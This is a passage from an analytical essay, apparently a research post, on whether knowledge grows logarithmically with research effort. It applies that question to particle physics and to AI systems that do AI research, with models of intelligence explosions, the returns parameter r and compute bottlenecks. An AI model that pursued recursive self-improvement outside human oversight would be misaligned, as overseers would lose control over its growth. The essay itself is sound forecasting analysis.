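In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing Rescher's law for science as a whole. They built yearly citation networks from 213 million publications and, separately, from 7.6 million patents. Their index of knowledge is the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. One treats the papers as separate items, and the other accounts for how they build on one another. The more the links between papers reduce uncertainty, the higher the index.

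The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose in nearly a straight line from 1920 to 2020. Kang and colleagues fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to the first 70 percent of the data, and the straight line forecast the rest better. In separate networks for mathematics, psychology, computer science and biology, the index also grew roughly linearly after a certain year. If the number of publications is a measure of effort, this pattern is the one Rescher's law describes.

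Some of this result may come from the index itself, because entropy is a logarithm. For a set of equally connected papers, it rises by one bit each time the number of papers doubles, so an exponentially growing set gains the same number of bits every year. Rescher's definition of knowledge had the same weakness. But the index responds to more than size. Its slope changes abruptly at certain dates without any unusual change in the number of publications, and these breaks are more common when a field has just produced a highly disruptive paper.

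A work is disruptive in this sense when later papers cite it without citing its sources. Researchers used the same measure to support a well-known claim that science has become less disruptive. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* reports that nearly all of that decline disappears after a correction for references missing from old database records. Kang and colleagues cite the decline to support their argument and use the measure to check their index, so both uses need to be re-examined.

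The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of effort. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, quotes an estimate that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023. By that estimate, the number of researchers grew about 2.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the number of papers. If both grew exponentially, knowledge is still logarithmic in the number of researchers, but with a steeper slope than in the number of papers.

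As a check that doesn't depend on citations, Kang and colleagues collected mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and measured the time from conjecture to proof, which showed no clear trend. Their list contains ten proofs from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, 19 from the 2000s and nine from the 2010s, which also looks fairly steady. But the list comes partly from Wikipedia and includes only proved conjectures, so it can't show whether the number of unsolved ones was growing.

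### How typical particle physics is

In *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, Spescha (2026) argues that sciences progress at different rates because of how researchers test their ideas. Results need to be true, detailed and stable when minor features of the experiment change. Tests also need to be fast, cheap and easy for many groups to run in parallel. Doing badly on any one of these is enough to make a field progress slowly.

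Particle physicists get very accurate results, but their tests are slow, expensive and hard to repeat elsewhere. A programmer can test new code within seconds, a chemist often has a result within hours or days, and a large medical trial takes years. Some particle-physics experiments take decades from first plans to reliable results. Spescha is concerned with how quickly researchers can change the experiment, not with the enormous rate at which a collider produces collisions. Early twentieth-century physicists could rebuild their apparatus and try again. As machines grew, theory increasingly determined what experimenters looked for, and automated analysis made unexpected results easier to miss.

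This makes particle physics unusual even within physics, where most researchers still work in small teams with equipment they can modify. Its discovery curve more closely resembles those for chemical elements and new drugs. Like particles, the elements form a short list whose last members are heavy, unstable and expensive to produce. Drug companies, like particle physicists, have spent exponentially more for a fairly steady number of discoveries.

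Spescha's argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and it explains the speed of progress better than the shape of the curve. Under a logarithmic law, researchers who test ten times as fast get only one extra step forward in the same time. But the cost of testing can change the shape. Spending on colliders rises faster than the number of experiments. For engineers who test their designs by computer simulation, the number of tests has risen faster than spending, because each simulation has become cheaper.

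Particle physics may also have reached a stage that other sciences will reach later. Spescha predicts that progress in any science will slow once its objects become too small, too large, too complex or too expensive to study easily. The discoverers of the muon worked on the same scale as a small biology laboratory does today, so biology could eventually slow down in the same way.

Spescha thinks technology as a whole has avoided this so far because engineers and money move from areas where testing has become difficult to areas where it has just become possible. A history of particle physics can't show this movement, because when a physicist leaves to work on something more promising in another field, their later discoveries count toward that field.

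## What happens when research output is reinvested

In the fields described so far, most research effort was funded from outside. Governments paid for colliders and companies hired crop breeders, and a discovery did little to increase the amount of research anyone could do next. An AI system that does AI research is different because its results can make it a better or faster researcher. The logarithmic law describes how output depends on effort, but here effort also depends on output, so calculating progress requires a model of both.

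### Yudkowsky's series

In Yudkowsky's 2013 draft, an AI system puts w units of work into improving itself, gains log(w), reinvests that gain, and so on, which gives the sum log(w) + log(log(w)) + ... for the total gain. Readers objected that the later terms are undefined. One suggested counting negative logarithms as zero, which would mean that too little work achieves nothing.

That fixes the arithmetic, but the system still behaves strangely, as though it lost its original abilities by improving itself. If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are to base ten, the system has 1,000 units of work to invest in the first round and only 3 in the second. In the final version, Yudkowsky adds the gain to the original work, and the process stops almost at once because a gain of 3 is tiny compared with the original 1,000.

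Even here, the system does its 1,000 units of work only once, whereas a researcher who gets better normally keeps working. While discussing the draft with readers, Yudkowsky also gave an equation for that case:

y′ = log(y)

Here y is all the work done so far, and y′ is the work done per unit of time. The solution has no simple formula, but for large t it grows roughly as t × ln(t), a little faster than a straight line. Take natural logarithms and a starting value of 1,000. The system at first does 6.9 units of work per unit of time. After 1,000 units of time, y is about 9,400. At a constant pace it would have reached 7,900, and at a constant percentage growth rate it would have reached a million. (The prime numbers thin out in the same way. Near a large number y, the average gap between them is about ln(y), so y climbs about as fast as the list of primes.)

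This process never levels off, unlike the published series, and its pace rises to 11.6 after 10,000 units of time. But Yudkowsky concluded that reinvestment makes little difference to the initial pace, which is true for this equation.

### What a unit of knowledge is worth

Like the series, the equation treats knowledge and work as if they had the same unit. In the notation of the logarithmic law, y is cumulative effort E and log(y) is knowledge K, so the equation sets the speed of research equal to K. Each additional unit of knowledge therefore adds one unit of work per unit of time, whether the system was already doing 7 units or 7,000.

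Many improvements multiply instead. If researchers halve the computation that an AI system needs, the same hardware can run twice as many copies, however many it ran before. Suppose, then, that each unit of knowledge multiplies research capability by a fixed factor, so that capability is exp(cK) for some constant c. With K = a ln(E), this gives

dE/dt = exp(cK) = exp(ac × ln E) = E^(ac)

The logarithm cancels out, so effort grows as a power of itself. The exponent ac combines how much knowledge the effort produces (a) with how much capability that knowledge produces (c). The table shows E for three values of ac, starting from 1.

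| Time t | ac = 0.5: E = (1 + t/2)² | ac = 1: E = e^t | ac = 1.5: E = 1/(1 − t/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

All three systems obey the same logarithmic law, but progress can slow down, stay steady or explode, depending on the value of ac. When ac is 0.5, capability grows linearly and knowledge grows logarithmically with time, so each advance in knowledge takes longer than the last. When ac is 1, capability grows exponentially and knowledge grows linearly. When ac is 1.5, both become infinite at t = 2.

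Suppose each tenfold increase in cumulative effort produces one step of progress. If each step makes the system ten times as productive, ac is 1 and growth is exponential. If each step makes it only 3.2 times as productive, ac is 0.5, and at 32 times, ac is 1.5. An intelligence explosion therefore needs very large gains from each step, but such gains are consistent with the logarithmic law.

A good fit to the history of particle physics would give a value for a, but the argument about AI also needs a value for c. In particle physics, c is probably close to zero, because knowing the mass of the Higgs boson, for example, doesn't make physicists much faster at finding the next particle. It could be much larger in a field that studies how to build better researchers.

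This result does not depend on the unit chosen for knowledge, even though that choice can turn a power law into a logarithm. Counting knowledge in half-steps doubles a, halves c and leaves ac unchanged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model of AI progress. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. The index rises roughly logarithmically, by about 6.5 points each time the computing power used for training is multiplied by e (2.72).

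Cunningham and colleagues assume that a better training algorithm raises the index as much as adding the computing power it saves would, and that algorithms become more efficient in proportion to cumulative research effort. In the notation above, a is then 6.5, so progress sustains itself if c is more than 1/6.5, which means each index point must make AI research about 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, but think it has been rising.

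### The returns parameter

Researchers usually state the condition in terms of a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times research capability doubles when cumulative research effort, E, doubles once. If capability is E^(ac), doubling E multiplies capability by 2^(ac), so r equals ac. Reinvestment leads to accelerating growth when r is above 1, exponential growth when it equals 1, and slowing growth when it is below 1.

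Forethought explains the threshold with a simple model in which AI systems write research papers. The model starts with one system, which writes one paper a month. Its papers make AI software more efficient, so the same hardware can run more copies, each as productive as the first. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later doubling takes more than the one before.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months per doubling | r | Result |
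|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | Progress accelerates |

Research gets harder in every row. In the first, the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of the number of systems, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In the last row, the number of papers needed rises by only half, so each doubling takes less time. Taken literally, that row implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't rule out an explosion, which depends on whether research gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

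Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Under this rule, a fizzle can be fast at first. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capability rises 32-fold in about ten months. By the same rule, the tenth doubling would take more than 14 months.

The threshold at 1 rests on strong assumptions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies it only after AI systems have taken over all of AI research. Until then, people do some of the research, and their number doesn't double when the software does.

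Partial automation weakens the loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if a company divides its research budget efficiently, 1 percent more AI labour raises total research effort by a percentage equal to AI labour's share of the budget. If r is 1.5 and the share is one half, the loop has a strength of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and progress slows. At a share of two thirds, the strength reaches 1, so the same r can be too low to keep progress from slowing early on but high enough later, when AI labour's share is larger.

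The threshold also holds only if no other input is scarce. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments, training data, and tasks that are hard to automate. The value of r could also start above 1 and fall as the remaining improvements run out, in which case an explosion would begin and then end.

### How literally to take the infinity

The infinite value at t = 2 comes partly from treating feedback as instantaneous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) instead follows the process one round at a time. In each round, an AI system helps build an improved version, which starts the next round. He calls the length of a round the generation time. It might be months if each round involves training a new model, or seconds if it involves rewriting the software around an existing one.

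A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity. Capability can become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and it has to shrink fast enough. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into a year. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, they don't, because that series has no finite sum. (It is essentially the same series that let Rescher's science on a fixed budget keep making discoveries forever.)

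Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. But growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. If each round adds the square of the current capability, a system that starts at 2 grows over four rounds to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Ord finds a milder course plausible, in which the growth rate rises while the rounds get shorter, growth then settles into a fast exponential, and it finally slows as capability nears some ceiling.

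He also shows that the relation between capability and progress need not be a power law. If a system's rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), where A is its capability, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Measurements over a limited range therefore can't show how far an acceleration would go. A measured r above 1 is evidence that progress would speed up for a while, which may be all that matters in practice.

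### Chollet's argument from the history of science

François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that history already shows what reinvestment does. Science produced the computer and the internet, which make scientists faster, and each discovery gives later researchers a better starting point. He adds that the number of scientists seems to have grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and that progress was therefore linear despite growing resources and constant reinvestment.

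In a later interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet calls science a good model for a self-improving AI system. When one part of a system improves, he says, another part becomes the bottleneck. In science, adding researchers increases the time spent communicating, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments need costlier equipment. He presents this as an intuition, not a proof. He also cites Collison and Nielsen's survey as showing a flat record in every discipline, but the scientists' ratings for physics declined after the 1930s.

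The 2012 essay supports the intuition with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each and choose the discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially.

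Chollet's numbers don't fit an exponential decline. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, but the second achieves 39 percent of the first's and the third 79 percent of the second's. A square root fits the total impact much better. If researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, the expected total after n researchers is about 816 × √n, which gives contributions of 816, 338 and 260 for the first three. The square root holds for about the first 16 researchers, after which the total starts to approach a ceiling. Over that range, returns in Chollet's simulation diminish more slowly than they would under a logarithmic law.

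Chollet then applies the exponential decline to an AI system that speeds up as it learns. Because the impact of successive discoveries shrinks exponentially, the system's total knowledge approaches a ceiling. Its speed is proportional to its knowledge, so its speed also approaches a ceiling, and the rate of progress falls towards zero. Reinvestment therefore ends in saturation whatever the model's other parameters are. Chollet accepts that progress might be exponential for a while if many big discoveries remained.

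The historical argument is better than the model, but it supports a different conclusion from his. When ac is 1, effort grows exponentially while knowledge grows in a straight line. If science had generated all of its own growth, its history would therefore put r at the threshold, not far below it. But much of the extra effort came from growing populations, rising university attendance and government decisions to spend more on research. The loop was therefore weaker, though the historical pattern alone can't show by how much.

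Chollet suggests that society adjusts the resources for science to keep progress at the pace it expects. That would explain the steady pace without a coincidence, but it would also mean that the pace partly reflects funding decisions. An AI system whose own improvements supplied the extra effort might progress very differently.

### Minds that copy themselves

Yudkowsky answered a 2017 essay by Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but denied that it was a good guide to AI. Human brains don't grow to hold more knowledge, and each new scientist must start from scratch, whereas a trained AI system can be copied with everything it knows. In terms of the equation, c has been small for human science because knowledge could improve the tools but not the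 researchers, and it might be much larger for AI systems.

Yudkowsky also objected to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, pointing out that world economic output has done so. Exponential economic growth is compatible with science advancing at a constant pace. If knowledge K grows linearly and productivity is proportional to exp(cK), where c is a positive constant, then productivity grows exponentially and the economy can too.

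For most of history, the number of human minds rose with knowledge. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises work by Davidson, who describes an old feedback loop in which more ideas led to more people, who had more ideas. In his version for AI, more ideas lead to more AI systems. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is faster than exponential growth. The loop later weakened as people in richer countries had fewer children, so a discovery no longer led to a larger supply of researchers.

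This history mostly supports the reply, with some qualifications. When more knowledge led to more people, growth accelerated, though very slowly by modern standards. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, and a growing population brought more farmers as well as more inventors, so we can't use the comparison with AI to estimate r.

Faster thinking might also speed up research less than proportionally. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still had to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. He was arguing that human thinking speed holds AI research back, and a much smaller gain would also support that argument. If the same relation held at every thinking speed, the pace of research would rise as thinking speed to the power 0.57. A system that could improve only its thinking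 speed would then need to double that speed about 1.8 times for each doubling of cumulative research to keep its progress from slowing.

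## What it implies for research done by AI

Most sciences don't turn their results into more research capacity. For particle physics, AI is extra effort from outside the field, and the logarithmic law gives a definite forecast of what that effort would achieve. Suppose a field's yearly effort has long doubled every 15 years, and AI systems then multiply it by 100 and hold it at that level.

### A burst, then a slowdown

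Effort that doubles every 15 years grows at a rate of ln(2)/15, or 4.6 percent a year, so the field's cumulative effort equals about 21.6 years of work at the latest yearly level. If AI raises effort to 100 times that level, the next ten years add the equivalent of 1,000 years of work. The total rises from 21.6 to 1,021.6, a factor of 47, or 5.56 doublings. Each doubling used to take 15 years, so the first decade produces about 83 years of progress at the old pace.

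The second decade adds another 1,000 years of work, but this only raises the total from 1,021.6 to 2,021.6 years. That is just under one doubling, or about 15 years of progress. The third decade yields about nine years of progress.

Much of the gain comes in the first year, when the field makes 37 years' worth of progress. After about 21 years, the field is back at its old pace and still slowing. A similar field without AI, whose effort kept doubling every 15 years, would overtake it after about 140 years. If effort in the AI-assisted field also kept doubling after the jump, its lead would settle at about 100 years.

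If output depends only on cumulative effort, 47 times the effort takes the field to where it would have been 83 years later, whether or not the relationship is logarithmic. Under the logarithmic law, each of those years brings the same amount of progress, but in a field close to saturation, they might bring hardly any discoveries.

Crowding would change the figure. If researchers get in each other's way so much that 100 times the effort counts as only ten times as much (λ = 1/2 in the crowding model), the first decade brings 52 years of progress and the second brings 23.

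Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) in *AI in Science*. In a field like the one above, that speedup would take between 20 and 435 times the old yearly effort, depending on which ends of his ranges apply. His prediction is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns, but it requires that the bottleneck in biology be effort of the kind AI can supply.

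### The tasks that stay slow

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in which AI speeds up some work but not all of it. (The recipe model is by a different Jones.) He divides a project into tasks and combines their outputs with a formula in which a parameter, θ, sets how much a slow task holds back the project. At θ = −1, the rate of progress is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, just as the average speed of a journey is the harmonic mean of the speeds over stages of equal length. If a driver covered half the distance instantly, the journey would still take half the original time.

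Suppose machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, and they become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. A third is roughly the non-labour share in American and OECD statistics. With θ = −1, those tasks use a third of the time as well as a third of the money. Removing them cuts the time to two thirds, and moving the freed money to the other tasks speeds those up by a factor of 1.5. Progress becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need microscopes, accelerators or buildings, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

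The gain is much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. The table shows the upper limit on this gain in the model, assuming infinitely capable machines. The last two columns convert that limit into years of progress at the old pace for the field whose effort used to double every 15 years.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Speed-up | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|---|
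| None | 2.25 | 15 | 9 |
| 25% | 4 | 23 | 11 |
| 50% | 9 | 36 | 13 |
| 90% | 225 | 101 | 15 |

In the top row, the field makes slightly less progress in the second decade than it would have made if it had never had AI and its effort had kept growing. The bottom row has 100 times the speed-up of the top row, but less than seven times as many years of progress in the first decade.

The value of θ matters a great deal, but the evidence for −1 is indirect. An earlier study estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1, but it compared teams that differed in their people, not their machines. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up remotely as much. The economist Bronwyn Hall makes a similar point about particle physics, where computers transformed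 important tasks but people still do a large share of the work.

He expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but particle physics perhaps only modestly. As a rough illustration, suppose accelerators and detectors take half the money in particle physics, and AI makes everything else instantaneous and free. The same arithmetic then gives a limit of 2 × 2 = 4, which would bring 23 years of progress in the first decade if money alone could speed up the construction of accelerators.

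Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the stages to get overall scientific productivity, so a tenfold improvement in any one stage improves the whole tenfold. This makes bottlenecks milder than in Benjamin Jones's model. But the first three terms are essentially probabilities, so they can't exceed one. A perfect AI designer could raise output a thousandfold if one candidate drug in a thousand works now, but could at most double it if one in two already works.

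The stages explain why they expect AI to do more for biology than for fundamental physics. Biologists have large databases of genes and proteins, and AI is already good at searching for designs in them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the standard example. Even in biology, the next stage can limit progress. One study they cite found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

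Particle physicists have plenty of data too, but nearly all of it agrees with the Standard Model. In an account that Agrawal and colleagues take from Charles Peirce, research starts with a surprising observation that existing theory can't explain. Colliders have produced few such observations lately. An AI system could search an enormous space of possible theories, but without anomalies it has little basis for judging which ones are better.

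### Particle theory in 2026

AI has contributed to particle theory this year, starting with a formula for gluons. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, positive or negative. According to a textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation when exactly one gluon has negative orientation and the rest have positive. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) show that this argument fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, which they call half-collinear.

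The physicists first calculated cases with up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, simplified the expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, valid for one type of decay. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week checking the calculations and writing the paper.

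The result has a narrow scope. The half-collinear arrangement requires either two time dimensions or complex-valued momenta, so no collider can test the formula directly. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that with more than three particles these amplitudes vanish in general, and treats the new values as a special case. Within that case, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) has already extended the method to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity. The theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had wondered about these processes for some fifteen years, told OpenAI that he had long suspected computers could take over the fiddly work of finding simple formulas.

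The models improved quickly after that. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with no published solutions, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60 percent in preliminary results in September, and that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of the full set soon afterwards. The Russian article *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) puts Astra's score at 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The physicists had at first marked several correct answers as wrong because of mistakes in their own solutions, which may explain the difference between the two scores.

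If a day of an expert's time costs $600, Astra is at least 200 times cheaper for this kind of problem. That is more than the hundredfold increase in the worked example, but it applies only to calculations whose answers can be checked. The models are still worse than experts at choosing which problems are worth a day's work.

In October the physicist Nathaniel Craig used Astra on a problem that had been open for more than fifty years. Theorists can calculate the proton's mass by replacing space and time with a grid of points, or lattice, but nobody knew how to put the whole Standard Model on one. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and the obvious way to place a left-handed particle on the lattice creates an unwanted right-handed partner. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Craig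 had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case he needed, and Astra took the lead on the proof.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, notes in his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never written a paper on lattice theory. The model supplied expertise that Craig would otherwise have needed from a collaborator. Woit could find only three other papers from the previous 25 years that tried to extend the same approach, so a shortage of people working on it may have mattered as much as its difficulty.

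OpenAI announced a larger result on 26 October. One of its unreleased models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind the forces in the Standard Model, and physicists had relied on it for decades without a rigorous proof of this. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and its computer-checked version has about a million lines. A committee of five physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof leaves open the other half of a famous prize problem, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

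Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement excludes. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the proof, agree in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof doesn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

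OpenAI's dates, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, suggest that the slow tasks are now formalizing and reviewing a proof. The model finished its proof in ordinary language on 9 September. Turning it into code that a computer could check took until 16 October, and the reviewers needed until November to establish that the code proved the right theorem. Even then, they didn't claim to fully understand the long version.

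The proof builds on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the missing input was skilled effort, which AI can now supply in quantity. Parts of theory may therefore be in the early, fast stage of the hundredfold example. Witten also thinks the proof is unlikely to change how physicists work, and he expects the massless-particle question to take much longer because nobody has left a similar programme to build on.

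None of these results adds a particle to the list or gives experimenters an anomaly to pursue. AI does help with experiments after the collisions have happened. It filters events at the LHC, and in forecasts for pairs of Higgs bosons, better neural networks have already improved sensitivity by as much as tripling the data would. In the search for a heavy Z′, the same improvement would extend the LHC's reach by only about half a TeV, because reach grows logarithmically with data. Better software probably couldn't gain even that much, because the search has so little background. Reaching much higher masses requires a new collider, and the next energy record isn't due until the mid-2070s.

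### Returns in AI research itself

Unlike particle physics, AI research does not need a 91-kilometre tunnel, and when an AI does the research, the results improve the AI itself. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the returns parameter r is above 1. In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r, which compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

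| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate is the one they consider most relevant to advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI produced it, using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort. Its 5th-to-95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1. The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder. A typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4 for r. But most programmers don't design algorithms, so their number is a poor measure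 of the effort spent improving them.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates. Improvements made after training, such as better prompting, multiply with improvements in training, and including them might double r. Better software also gives AI systems new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, and including those might double r again. Forethought's best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. For comparison, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the American economy.

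The last adjustment goes the other way, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and some algorithms were worth inventing only because bigger computers became available. Assuming hardware stays fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the differences between the measured values.

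The remaining range of r allows very different futures. If the first doubling of AI software takes a month and r is 0.5, software improves 13-fold in a year. If r is 2, improvement in the model becomes infinite within three and a half months.

### Can computing power hold it back?

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need computing power. If AI systems multiply the labour but the number of chips stays the same, progress might soon depend on the chips alone. Davidson examines this possibility in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a formula of the same type as Benjamin Jones's. Its parameter, ρ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If the two start out equally important, unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 32 at ρ = −0.2, about 6 at −0.4, and 2 at −1, the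 value Jones prefers for research in general.

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change that ratio by many factors of ten. They also describe workplaces that add workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a small survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

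His most specific reply is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson points out that the world's chips can run fewer of these experiments than a decade ago, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software kept improving. Forethought adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

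A commenter on Davidson's post found a problem with the formula by imagining a company with today's computers but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Applied to Bob's company, the formula implies that no number of brilliant colleagues could make it more than a few times faster, but real companies are far faster than that. The ceiling therefore depends on assuming that labour and computing power happen to be equally scarce today, which nobody has measured.

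These arguments are stronger evidence against a low ceiling than for a high one. Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could, within a year, have the same effect as multiplying training computing power by 100,000.

Even if AI could speed up research by a factor of at most about 30, progress could be dramatic for a year. Once research reached that ceiling, better AI could no longer speed it up. The feedback loop would break, and AI research would then behave like the field in the hundredfold example. Suppose cumulative research effort has doubled every year and software efficiency every six months, which makes r equal to 2. If the pace of research then jumps to 30 times its old level and stays there, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a nearly 500-fold gain in efficiency. The second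 year brings just under one year of progress and the third about seven months.

Training time could also be a bottleneck, since large models take months to train. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of the gains in software efficiency to shorten training and the rest to train more capable models. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could finish each training run in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times the effective computing power. The models would be smaller than they could otherwise have been, but that would probably be worth it in a race where models go out of date within weeks.

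### The pace in late 2026

Evidence now available from the companies is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

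A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said in an interview that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have had newer models in mind than the October report covered. As reported, though, his remark is a judgement about causes, without measurements like those in the October report.

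The index can rise steadily even if AI is helping. Under a logarithmic law with exponentially growing effort, a one-off gain in productivity moves the line up without making it steeper. If AI made every researcher 1.5 times as productive in a field whose effort doubles every year, the field would move seven months ahead and then continue at its old pace. For the line to become permanently steeper, AI's contribution has to keep growing fast enough to add noticeably to the growth in people and chips.

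The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has recently risen above its trend. It had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. By the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use, slightly more than doubling the computing power used for training would produce the same jump, so a bigger budget could explain it without any feedback from AI research.

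Several more above-trend scores would be stronger evidence, particularly if spending on chips had not accelerated at the same time.

### Which forecasts assume a logarithm

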